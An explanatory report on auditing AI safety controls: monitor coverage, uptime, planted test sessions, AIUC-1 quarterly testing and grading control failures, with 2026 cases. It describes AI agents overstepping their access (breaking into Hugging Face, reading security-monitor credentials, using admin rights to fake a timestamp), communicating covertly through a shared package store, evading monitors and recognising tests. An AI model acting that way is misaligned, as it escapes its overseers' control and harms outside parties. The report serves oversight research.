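Coverage is the share of the items a control should have handled that it did handle. For a monitor of internal agents, the calculation is:

coverage = sessions with a complete monitor record ÷ all sessions on an independent list

The list of agent sessions could come from the system that assigns computers to jobs, since an agent can't run without a computer. A session counts as covered only if the monitor read all of it, so an eight-hour session doesn't count if the monitor stopped after the first hour.

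Suppose the agents ran 10 million sessions in a year and the monitor has complete records for 9,990,000 of them. Coverage is 99.9 per cent, but the monitor missed 10,000 sessions, and how much that matters depends on why it missed them.

Suppose also that agents tried something harmful in 100 of the 10 million sessions. If network faults lost the 10,000 records at random, each harmful session had a one in 1,000 chance of being among them. The monitor then had about a 90 per cent chance (0.999^100) of reading all 100, so the gap is tolerable for many purposes.

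Suppose instead that the 10,000 sessions all came from one team, whose launch script bypasses the log. The company's coverage is still 99.9 per cent, but that team's is zero, and its agents may maintain the machines that hold the model weights. It would be worse if the agents themselves caused the gap, because an agent has most reason to avoid the monitor when it is doing what the monitor looks for. The unseen sessions could then include all 100 harmful ones.

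An examiner can tell random losses from losses with a common cause by sorting the unseen sessions by team, date, launch method, agent version and access rights. If the losses were random, every group would be missing about 0.1 per cent of its sessions, so a team with 20,000 sessions would be missing about 20. If it is missing 4,000, the losses have a common cause. A developer that publishes its overall coverage should therefore also publish the lowest coverage for any group of agents with sensitive access.

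According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one setting disabled both the biological-weapons filter and the log of what it flagged on the platforms that outside contractors used to talk to Anthropic's models. This lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The company's February 2026 risk report had not treated those platforms as a source of risk. A coverage figure calculated from the report's list of products would also have left them out of the total, so it could have reached 100 per cent even while the filter was off on them.

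### Uptime

Uptime is the share of time a control was working when it should have been. If a monitor is meant to run continuously and is down for 8.76 of the 8,760 hours in a year, its uptime is 99.9 per cent. If 10 million sessions were spread evenly over the year, the monitor would miss 10,000 of them. If the outage came when traffic was four times the usual rate, the monitor would miss 40,000 sessions and coverage would fall to 99.6 per cent.

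Measured uptime also depends on what counts as working. Many status checks test only whether a program responds, but a monitor can respond all day while a broken connection keeps sessions from reaching it. A better check sends a marked, harmless session from the launch system to the reviewers' queue every few minutes and counts any interval when the session doesn't arrive as downtime.

### Alerts raised and closed

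A count of alerts means little without the number of sessions it covers. A fall from 3,000 alerts in one quarter to 1,500 in the next may mean only that the agents ran half as many sessions. Developers also need to specify the stage at which they counted alerts, because many systems pass the first alerts through a second filter before anyone sees them.

The number of open alerts should balance in the way that a stock of goods does:

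open at the start + raised − closed = open at the end

If a developer starts a quarter with 200 open alerts, raises 3,000 and closes 2,900, it should finish with 300. If the ticketing system shows only 250, then 50 alerts have left it without a recorded decision. Dividing 2,900 by 3,000 gives a closure rate of 97 per cent, but if 200 of the closed alerts dated from the previous quarter, reviewers closed only 2,700 of the new ones, or 90 per cent.

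A closure rate of 100 per cent doesn't show that reviewers made good decisions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flagged faulty training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model learns). Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false positives, and those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

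### Time to detect and time to respond

Time to detect runs from the start of a harmful event to the first alert that reaches someone able to act on it. Time to respond runs from that alert until someone has stopped the harm. Both depend heavily on which moments the developer picks as the start and end.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the main part of the attack from 8 July and the internal alert that led OpenAI to its own agents to 19 July, so detection took 11 days. Counted from May, when the activity leading up to the attack began, it took at least seven weeks. But a monitoring tool had flagged some of that activity on 27 June, and according to CyberScoop OpenAI let the run continue until a service failed on 4 July. If the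 June alert counts as detection, OpenAI detected the problem before the attack and took a week to respond.

Averages also include only the events that someone eventually found. Suppose a developer finds nine events within an hour each and reports an average time to detect of one hour. Months later, it finds a tenth event from the same quarter that went unnoticed for 90 days. The average is now about nine days, although the median is still one hour. The developer reported the original average honestly but should now correct it. A delay this long is realistic. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents disclosed in July 2026 dated from April and went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter to the company from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress.

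### Figures that developers have published

Few developers have published measures like these. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers monitoring that reviews agents' sessions after the fact. GovAI knew of only two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published information about their offline monitoring. It asks developers to report the share of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment and the time between an attack and its detection.

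Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which covers February to mid-July, comes closest to meeting the first request. The shares below come from rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document. A scaffold is the software that lets a model work as an agent. Extended thinking is reasoning the model writes out before it answers, and a tool call is an agent's instruction to another program.

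| Anthropic's internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended thinking from common agent scaffolds | Response only | All |
| Responses with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Response only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding scaffolds | Request and response | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Request and response | 0.2% |
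| Everything else | Request and response | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage removes false positives and passes about 50 sessions a week to human reviewers, a rate of about 2,600 a year. An outsider can learn much more from the table than from a statement that the company monitors its agents. The table also shows why a single coverage figure for the whole company would mislead. In the category monitored at 0.2 per cent, the monitor would have a one in 500 chance of reading a given harmful tool call. If an agent made 500 calls and the monitor sampled them independently, it would have a 63 per cent chance of reading at least one, but that call would probably be harmless.

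According to rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in that 0.2 per cent category. Anthropic says its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, which it generally checked afterwards through automated review of a sample of transcripts. The shares in the table also look like settings rather than measurements. An examiner would want to know what share of each category the monitors actually read each month, which only the logs can show.

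Anthropic has published one result from a control on its training environments. In April 2026 it froze changes to the environments for roughly a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could win by cheating. It put the flagged environments back into use only after repairing them.

OpenAI's published results are less detailed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that works on its own for very long periods. After the model took unwanted actions in internal use, OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it, after which the user decides whether the model may continue. OpenAI reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of its safeguards since it began restoring access "several weeks ago".

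That is a claim about a period, but the post gives no start date and no number of sessions, alerts or pauses. The claim also covers only limited internal use of one model, not OpenAI's research workloads, from which agents had broken into Hugging Face that same month. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. Because the replay ran before the period began, it is evidence about the safeguards' design. OpenAI also notes that the model did not necessarily repeat the same actions in the replay.

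### Goals and plans

Other statements describe what developers intend. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused more on internal coding use than on research. The company now has "the goal of covering all workloads where the model is connected to tools". It also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something concerning. It expects the staff it pages to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

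OpenAI could show whether it met these goals by publishing, for each quarter, the share of tool-connected workloads it monitored and the share of alerts that met each time limit. The notification limit starts when the monitor flags the activity, so OpenAI could meet it even if the monitor reviewed a session three days late. OpenAI would need to report separately how long the monitor took to flag the activity.

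In the same report, OpenAI says that the monitoring now in place would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This may well be true, but OpenAI made that judgement after it had learned what to look for.

Anthropic's August post says the company has extended offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use, but gives no percentage. In an earlier risk report, Anthropic had said only that it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring. Google DeepMind has published a roadmap for monitoring the internal agents that write its code, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, but a roadmap is not evidence of how a control has operated.

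### What makes a record trustworthy

An examiner can use these measures only if the underlying records are sound. Accountants put particular weight on records made at the time. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that without such records and independent verification, oversight of AI begins too late. A written policy states what a company meant to do, but it doesn't show that a check took place on a particular date and produced a particular result.

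People who reconstruct events afterwards already know how things turned out, and they may have reasons to prefer one version. A record made at the time avoids both problems, though whoever made it could still have lied. Reconstruction is still better than nothing. Anthropic had kept the contractors' transcripts, so it could run a newer model over them and have staff read the suspicious ones. Staff could look for past misuse this way, but they could not recover the decisions the filter would have made at the time.

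A trustworthy record must also be complete. If the system numbers its entries in sequence, a missing number reveals a deleted entry, but an activity that was never logged leaves no gap. rud.is describes a case from Anthropic's risk report in which agents working for an employee whose AI use was not logged deleted a large number of computing jobs. The company found out from the damage. Anthropic believes that the agent responsible meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this without a record.

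Records also need protection from later change. One common method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if one character of the text changes. The system calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint of entry n = hash(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

If someone alters entry 500 in a log of 10,000, the fingerprints from entry 500 onwards no longer match. Anyone who controls the whole log could quickly recalculate all 9,501 of them, so the developer has to send the latest fingerprint to an outsider at regular intervals. The outsider only needs to keep these fingerprints and compare them with the log's later, which doesn't require seeing the log itself. The method cannot detect an entry that was false when the system wrote it.

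The system under observation must not be able to alter the record. This matters more for AI agents than for most accounting software, because agents look for ways around obstacles. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent in training that had to make a post on a test website show a particular update time. The site had no function for this, so the agent looked around, found that its browser had full administrative rights, and used them to change the time. An agent with similar rights on the machine that stores its session log could change the log too. The log should therefore be kept on a separate system with its own clock, where agents can add entries but cannot edit or delete them. Preferably, the same restriction applies to the team that runs the agents.

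Keeping every record puts privacy at risk, since logs of sessions and requests contain private data. According to rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly because some attacks are visible only across many requests. That helps its own staff detect attacks, but an examiner could re-read only the previous 30 days of requests. A developer can keep the counts, times, versions and fingerprints for longer than the content. Those records would be evidence that the filter ran, but an examiner couldn't use them to check its decisions.

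### What a log leaves out

A control's log records what the control caught but not what it missed. Suppose a monitor reads all 10 million sessions in a year, and reviewers confirm that 40 of its alerts concerned harmful behaviour. The monitor caught every harmful session if there were 40 that year, but only 10 per cent of them if there were 400. The log and the coverage, uptime and closure figures would be the same in both cases.

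*Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, objects to Anthropic's use of automated monitoring as reassurance that it would notice a badly misbehaving model. The company did not notice its models hacking real websites during evaluations until events at OpenAI prompted it to review the transcripts. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, developers also report that some models can evade monitoring, and Anthropic has said that models may understand their oversight better than researchers believe.

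A second source of reports gives a rough estimate of how many harmful sessions a monitor misses. Suppose a monitor flagged 40 sessions that were confirmed as harmful. Employees who had not seen its alerts reported 10 harmful sessions, eight of which the monitor had flagged. If the employees' reports are a fair sample of all harmful sessions, the monitor catches about 80 per cent of them, so there were about 50 in total and it missed about 10.

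OpenAI has published such a comparison, reporting that its monitor flagged every session that employees had independently flagged. GovAI replies that outsiders learn little from this if employees notice only the obvious cases. If the year also contained 200 harmful sessions too subtle for either employees or the monitor to notice, the calculation would still give a total of 50, while the monitor's true detection rate would be 16 per cent. Planting harmful sessions avoids part of this problem because the developer knows how many it planted.

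## Tests repeated through the period

Planting harmful sessions is one of a wider group of tests in which someone deliberately attacks a control, already knowing what it should do. Developers commonly run such tests before they release a model. Suppose a developer tests a misuse filter on 3 February and releases the model a week later. The result describes how that filter performed, at those settings and with that model, against the attacks the testers knew in February. By June the developer may have raised the score at which the filter blocks and connected two new products, and outsiders will have had four months to look for ways past the filter. The February result is still true of the February system, but few people are using that system in June. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading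 "within days or weeks".

A developer can repeat its tests on a schedule, whenever something changes, or continuously.

Regular testing limits how long a fault can go unnoticed. If a filter breaks on a random day and stays broken, a reliable quarterly test will find the fault after about six and a half weeks on average, and after 13 weeks at worst. Tests may miss a fault that starts and ends between them. They work better if the team that runs the filter doesn't know the date, because otherwise it can check its settings the day before.

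Tests triggered by a change, such as a new model, a reworded instruction or a different threshold, check a control when it is most likely to break. They depend on the developer noticing the change and deciding that it warrants a test. They also miss cases where attackers learn something new but the developer has changed nothing.

A standing bug bounty, an offer to pay outsiders who find and report a weakness, helps with that last case. People can test the control on any day, with methods the developer hasn't thought of. But a month without reports may only mean that nobody was looking, so a developer that cites a lack of reports as evidence should also publish how many people took part and for how long. Someone who wants to use a weakness also has little reason to report it for a bounty.

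### Planted cases in live traffic

Planted cases test the whole process on ordinary days, from the monitor to the reviewers. For a monitor of internal agents, a small team would write sessions in which an agent appears to do something forbidden, such as copying a dummy file that looks like model weights. The team launches these sessions through the normal system and keeps a sealed list of them. Neither the monitor nor the reviewers should be able to tell them from real sessions.

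Suppose the team plants 200 sessions in a year.

| Stage | Sessions that got this far | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | 200 | – |
| Reached the monitor | 194 | 6 |
| Raised an alert | 172 | 22 |
| Reviewer called an engineer | 160 | 12 |

The control missed 40 of the 200, or 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 15 to 26 per cent. A developer that tested only the monitor would have reported a miss rate of 11 per cent (22 of 194), because it would have left out the lost sessions and the alerts that reviewers wrongly dismissed.

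Tests scattered at random through the year are more likely to catch a short failure than tests run in a few batches. Suppose the monitor goes down for one week. If the team plants its 200 sessions in four batches of 50, one day each quarter, there is about a 92 per cent chance that none falls in that week. If it scatters them at random over the year, that chance is about 2 per cent. Both plans take the same effort and estimate the average miss rate equally precisely, but only the scattered one gives good evidence about the weeks between the quarterly test days.

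The estimate can be too favourable for two reasons. Planted sessions may be easier to spot than real ones, especially if the people who write them also built the monitor. Frequent planted sessions also keep reviewers alert. In the earlier example, 12 of a year's 12,000 alerts concerned real harm, and 172 planted alerts would outnumber them by 14 to one. Reviewers who expect a test most days will probably read more carefully than reviewers who have seen only false alarms for months. This helps while the programme runs, but the measured rate would no longer apply if the developer stopped planting sessions.

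### AIUC-1 and its quarterly tests

AIUC-1 is an example of a testing schedule that a certifier wrote and sells. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, launched the standard in 2025. According to Schellman (2026), the first accounting firm that AIUC authorised to audit against the standard, AIUC worked on it with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance, the non-profit research organisation MITRE and more than 60 corporate security leaders. The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

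To get a certificate, a company first agrees with its auditor which agent the assessment will cover. According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026), AIUC then looks for gaps in the company's controls, helps to close them, and runs its own technical tests on the agent. Finally, the auditor examines the evidence, which includes production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba (2026), another accounting firm that AIUC has accredited. The number of tests varies with the agent. KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 on one of its own AI platforms, including tests for invented answers and prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains hidden instructions.

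An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, but stays valid only if technical testing takes place at least every three months. Five of the controls listed in CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* require outside testers to test at that interval. They cover harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's purpose, other high-risk outputs the company has identified, invented answers, and tool calls that go beyond what the agent may do. These repeated tests come much closer to showing how the controls worked over a year than a single test before release does.

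The standard requires less for severe risks, though. Its society area covers cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse, and the two controls in CompliancePoint's list require a company to "implement or document guardrails" against them, but neither mentions a quarterly test. A company could perhaps satisfy them with documentation alone, so a buyer worried about those risks would need to ask what testing took place.

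The standard makes the company responsible for changes between quarterly tests. The company must document which changes need formal review and test the system internally before deploying them. If a company changes its agent's model nine times a year, four rounds of outside tests can cover at most four of the nine versions, and the evidence on the rest comes from the company itself.

The consequences of a failed retest are also unclear. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, a company that sells testing of AI systems, found no published procedure or grace period. A certificate is much stronger evidence if it lapses on the day of a failed test than if it stays valid while the company makes repairs, and buyers can't tell from the standard which applies. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest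 retest, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

In October 2026 the AICPA, the body behind the SOC 2 criteria, partnered with AIUC on a certification for AI systems and agents. The partners say it provides the first comprehensive independent review of the business risk of these systems (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

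SOC 2 Type 2 and AIUC-1 could complement each other. In a SOC 2 Type 2 examination, an accountant can check a company's change records for the whole period, while AIUC-1 tests measure how an agent responds to attack on a few dates. If the accountant confirmed from the change records that the agent tested in February ran unchanged until May, the February result would be good evidence for April. This would work only if both examinations covered the same agent over the same months, and the company has a lot of influence over the scope of each.

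### The tester's incentives

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes possible. Zeltser thinks this raises the most important question about AIUC-1. He compares it to credit rating agencies taking fees from the companies they rated, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He also cites security researcher Zack Korman's view that the arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step.

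AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. Co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance offers a third way to align incentives, between top-down regulation and leaving safety to the AI companies. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly argues that compulsory liability insurance would make insurers risk their own capital on their assessments of risk.

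The reply is partly convincing, because the rating agencies in Zeltser's comparison had no such stake in the debts they rated. But most of the money at risk is not AIUC's. According to Mindgard, AIUC designs and prices the policies, a licensed insurer issues them and pays the claims, and AIUC earns a commission that may shrink when losses are high. This gives AIUC a weaker incentive than paying the claims itself would. The incentive also applies only to customers who buy the insurance, although other companies can rely on the certificate too. It is weakest for catastrophic harm, where the damage could far exceed any policy's limit.

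AIUC's help with closing gaps is a separate problem, because AIUC advises a company on its weaknesses and then tests whether they are gone. Brundage and colleagues want audit firms to keep assurance strictly separate from other work such as consulting. (Two of the paper's many authors work for AIUC.) The accounting firms aren't part of this advisory work, and Schellman says that it only assesses and doesn't give advice. But the firms don't run the adversarial tests, and AIUC decides which firms may audit. Sensiba received full accreditation after AIUC watched it carry out an audit.

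AIUC could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many agents have failed a quarterly test and what happened to their certificates. Outsiders could then judge whether the tester is strict from its record rather than from its incentives.

### Repeated tests at the large developers

Anthropic has published results from two rounds of attacks on its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen requests to its models and the models' answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in the first round, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over about two months attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets the model to answer every question on a forbidden list. The prototype blocked too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a new version and opened it to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. In that round, 339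 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking it. Four passed all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak.

The second round involved similar effort but had a different result. Both the version and the attackers had changed, so the figures can't show which change made the difference. They do show that a clean result for one version is little evidence about the next.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, measures the effort an attack takes. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first, and more than seven hours, about one working day, in the second. Effort is a better measure than pass or fail here because AISI found such a jailbreak in every system it tested. The comparison may understate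 the improvement if the experts became more skilled between the tests.

In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI describes a longer exchange with the same institute. The company says that AISI began testing its controls against biological misuse in May 2025, and that the work covered ChatGPT Agent and later GPT-5. AISI sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, some of which led to repairs. The number of reports shows that testing continued over several months, but not whether the controls were harder to defeat at the end. To show that, AISI would have to rerun the old attacks alongside new ones and publish how much effort each round took.

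OpenAI reran old cases in the replay for its long-running model, but only once. To support a claim about the months that followed, it would have to repeat the replay at intervals.

### Findings that lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding come with a list of the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the route by which users reach the model, rather than every finding expiring after the same length of time. When a condition stopped holding, the finding would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed it. Developers would tell auditors about changes in advance, and software would check for unreported changes. Deep assessments of matters that change slowly, such as governance and incident response, would take place only once or twice a year, while automated monitoring would cover things that can change daily.

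Suppose an examiner tests a developer's monitor of internal agents on 1 February and makes four findings. On 10 May the developer replaces the agents' model with a more capable one but does not change the monitor.

| Finding on 1 February | Condition | Status on 10 May |
|---|---|---|
| Every session reaches the monitor | Agents start through the tested launch system | Stands, if the new agents do too |
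| The monitor flags about 90% of planted sessions | Same monitor, same threshold, same agent model and tools | Lapses |
| Reviewers open alerts within 24 hours | No more than 1,500 alerts a month | Stands until alerts exceed 1,500 |
| Only two people can change the threshold | Same access rules | Stands |

The detection finding lapses even though nobody touched the monitor, because the agents it watches have changed. If the examiner finishes a retest on 24 May, the developer has had no valid finding on detection for two weeks. A good result would also cover those two weeks, provided the setup had stayed the same since 10 May. After a poor result, the developer would have to review two weeks of sessions, and any harm would already have happened. The developer could avoid the gap by testing the new agents against the monitor before the switch. The claim for the year would then consist of two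 dated findings, one for each model, with the second starting on 10 May.

The hardest part is deciding which changes call for a new test. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on what should trigger a new certification, whereas financial auditors have materiality thresholds. They also warn auditors against overreacting, and an auditor who retested a fast-moving developer after every change would be testing constantly. But if only large changes count, a developer could avoid a retest by making many small ones. One solution is to measure each change from the last version tested, so that small changes add up. A developer could also rerun a short automatic test after every change and call the auditor only when the result changes by more than an agreed amount.

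Conditions that depend on the outside world are also difficult to monitor. A finding that a misuse filter works should probably lapse when someone publishes a new attack that works on similar filters. The developer's own systems would record no change, so someone has to keep track of new attacks.

### Attacks that nobody chose at random

If an agent resists 5,000 attacks, the sampling formula would put the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.06 per cent, but the formula assumes a random sample of the attacks the agent will face. Testers choose theirs from a library of known attacks. Mindgard says that AIUC-1's library has more than 5,000 scenarios and that the number reflects coverage of categories of attack, with many variations on the same technique. An agent that resists one variation will often resist similar ones, so 5,000 passes may amount to a few hundred independent results. Those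 passes are even weaker evidence of how the agent would handle attacks that don't exist yet.

Refreshing the library helps, and AIUC updates its scenarios every quarter. But when the scenarios change, a fall in the pass rate from 99 to 95 per cent could mean that the agent got worse or that the test got harder. The tester can separate the two by keeping part of the library fixed. The fixed part becomes less useful as developers fix the failures it exposes and perhaps train on them, so a steady score on old attacks is best read as a check that nothing has broken.

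Failed attacks don't prove that a system is secure, only that the testers' effort was not enough to break it. A report on repeated tests should therefore state, for each round, the hours spent, the testers' skill, and what they could see of the system.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Newer models may well do better.

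The risk that a model recognises a test and behaves differently depends on the control. A small classifier that scores one request at a time does not act strategically to pass a test, though something artificial in the way testers write may still affect its scores. The risk is greater for refusal training, because the model under test is itself the control and could refuse in a test what it would allow in use. Repeating the test every quarter doesn't reduce this risk, since the model can recognise the fourth test as easily as the first, and four good results would then be wrong for the same reason.

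Developers can make planted cases harder to recognise by building them from real sessions and changing as little as possible. They can also test whether the model recognises planted cases by giving it a mix of planted and real sessions and asking which are planted. If it can tell them apart, developers should treat the detection rate from those planted sessions as a best case.

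## Control failures and how to grade them

An examiner who finds that a monitor misses sessions planted to test it, or that its log has a gap, must then grade the fault as a control deficiency, a significant deficiency or a material weakness. A company with a material weakness cannot call its controls effective.

### How auditors grade a fault

Suppose one employee can both add suppliers to a company's payment system and approve payments to them. Under the PCAOB's rules, the auditor grades this fault by whether there is a reasonable possibility that the company's controls would let a misstatement through and how large it could be, regardless of whether the employee has stolen anything.

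To assess likelihood, the auditor considers how easily the assets could be stolen, how much judgement it takes to work out the amounts, how the faulty control interacts with others, and what the fault may lead to later. Amounts that take more judgement leave more room for error. The auditor doesn't have to state a percentage. To assess size, the auditor looks at the amounts exposed to the fault and the volume of transactions, both now and in future periods. A fault in the payment system, for example, is more serious if the company plans to move all its purchasing there next year.

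Several lesser faults can together amount to a material weakness, so the PCAOB tells auditors to consider together any faults that affect the same account. Suppose an auditor treats $5 million as material and finds three faults in purchasing that affect the same account, each of which could let through a $2 million error. None reaches the threshold alone, but together they could allow $6 million in errors and may be a material weakness. Auditors don't have to search for faults that fall short of a material weakness even in combination, so a company with a clean opinion may still have lesser faults.

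A second control can lower the grade of a control failure if it is precise enough. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2*, which is no longer in force, gives an example involving transactions between parts of the same company. No single transaction was material, and monthly checks should have caught a material error, so the failure was a significant deficiency, not a material weakness. It was still more than a minor deficiency because the monthly checks would have missed smaller errors that mattered.

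Four findings are in themselves signs of a material weakness: fraud of any size by senior managers, a correction of a material error in published accounts, a material error that the auditor found and the company's controls would have missed, and ineffective oversight by the audit committee. The PCAOB also has a more general test. The auditor treats a fault as a sign of a material weakness if it might prevent prudent officials who knew of it from concluding that they had reasonable assurance about the company's records.

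### Putting a harm in place of a misstatement

An examiner who grades an AI developer's faults this way needs a substitute for the material misstatement. The obvious candidate is a harm that the developer's safety framework promises to prevent. The adaptation below is a proposal, not an existing standard.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets suitable goals, which are to prevent the theft, sabotage or manipulation of the company's models, prevent dangerous use of them, and ensure that they do not cause harm on their own. A material weakness would then be a fault, or a combination of faults, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the developer will not prevent such a harm or detect it in time. A significant deficiency would be less severe but important enough to report to the board members who oversee safety. Any other fault would be a control deficiency.

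"In time" is a stricter condition here than in accounting, since a monthly check can still correct a ledger but can't undo a theft.

If a claim covers the whole year, an examiner should grade each fault at its worst point rather than as it stands on the last day, and state when the fault began and ended.

| What an auditor considers | Equivalent for an AI risk control |
|---|---|
| Amounts exposed to the fault | What the unmonitored agents or unfiltered users could do, and which systems they could reach |
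| Volume of transactions, now and in future | Sessions or requests affected, and those planned for models still to come |
| How easily someone could steal the asset | How hard an agent or attacker would try to get past the control |
| Precision of a compensating control | Whether the other control could stop the harm before it was complete |
| Correction of published accounts | Correction of a published risk rating or incident report |
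| Material error that the auditor found first | Serious incident that an outsider found first |
| Fraud by senior managers | Leaders who knowingly bypass a release gate or misreport a test |

The grade of a control failure depends largely on which harms count. Under a definition that includes any harm a model causes on its own, an agent that deletes a colleague's files could reveal a material weakness. A developer that counts only mass casualties could lose control of its agents for a month and report a minor deficiency. A workable definition might include any break-in at another organisation by the developer's own agents, any loss of control over model weights, and any substantial help with the weapons that the misuse filters cover.

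### Rare harms and controls that fail together

The likelihood needed for the top grade should fall as the possible harm grows. An auditor would probably consider a one in 1,000 chance of a misstatement too remote for a material weakness. But if a fault creates a one in 1,000 chance, over a year, of an attack that kills 100,000 people, the expected loss is 100 lives a year. For example, an examiner might require a one in 20 chance for a break-in that exposes a few hundred records, but only one in 10,000 for an attack that kills thousands.

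Nobody can measure a one in 10,000 chance from a year of logs, so the examiner would have to estimate the risk from what the agents could reach and which barriers still worked, and two careful examiners could disagree. The prudent official test helps because it doesn't require a number. The examiner can ask whether a careful person who knew about the fault would have let the agents keep running.

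The PCAOB notes that an account can generally be overstated by no more than its recorded amount, but can be understated by more, since a missing debt could be of any size. Faults in AI controls resemble understatements, because the record of what an agent was supposed to do doesn't limit what it could have done.

Compensating controls are the hardest part of the method to transfer. Suppose a network barrier and a monitor each fail to stop one attack in ten. If their failures are unrelated, one attack in 100 gets past both. If the same cause disables both, as many as one in ten can get through, in which case the second control adds nothing.

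Shared causes are common in AI systems. Anthropic used records of real break-ins by its models to test new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after a session. In one case the model had reasoned that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted that reasoning. Agents can also attack the controls directly. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, agents read 956 secrets from the company's secrets store on 19 July 2026, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. That tool had raised the alert about unusual activity less than three hours earlier.

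A control must also be running to compensate for another that fails. OpenAI and Anthropic have both pointed out that safeguards on their released products would have flagged or blocked much of what their agents did in the incidents below. Both companies had left those safeguards off to measure what the models could do. The safeguards may be part of a good repair, but they did not reduce the severity of the original fault.

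### Four failures from 2026

The grades in the following table come from applying the adapted scheme to published facts and are not findings by the companies or an auditor. The last two cases involve a filter and a training rule that Anthropic itself reported as broken.

| Failure | Control that failed | Known period | Developer noticed | Public disclosure | Likely grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
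| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Containment and incident response | 26 May to 20 July 2026, with a short break in July | 27 June (no action against the run), then 19 July | 21 July | Material weakness |
| Anthropic's models enter outside systems | Containment | January to 23 July 2026 | 24 July, and August for a fourth incident | 30 July, later for the fourth | Material weakness, less clearly |
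| Biological-weapons filter off for contractors | Misuse filter and its log | May 2025 to April 2026 | By April 2026 | 14 August | Material weakness |
| Accidental training on models' reasoning | Rule against such training | Start not stated, to spring 2026 | By April 2026 | By 31 August | Significant deficiency, possibly worse |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The agents worked in closed environments with no direct internet access, but they could all reach an internal package store, an Artifactory server that supplied software for them to install.

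On 12 May an agent in an earlier training run left a note there asking others for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and began to reply. They did not need to exploit a security flaw to do this, because OpenAI had given them a shared login. By 26 May agents had also tricked the store into fetching outside web pages. An internal team noticed some of this activity around that time.

Several faults then combined. Responders traced the 27 June alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board, but advised that the run could continue. OpenAI says its detection and response leaders still did not understand in early July why the agents' communication mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as a record of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

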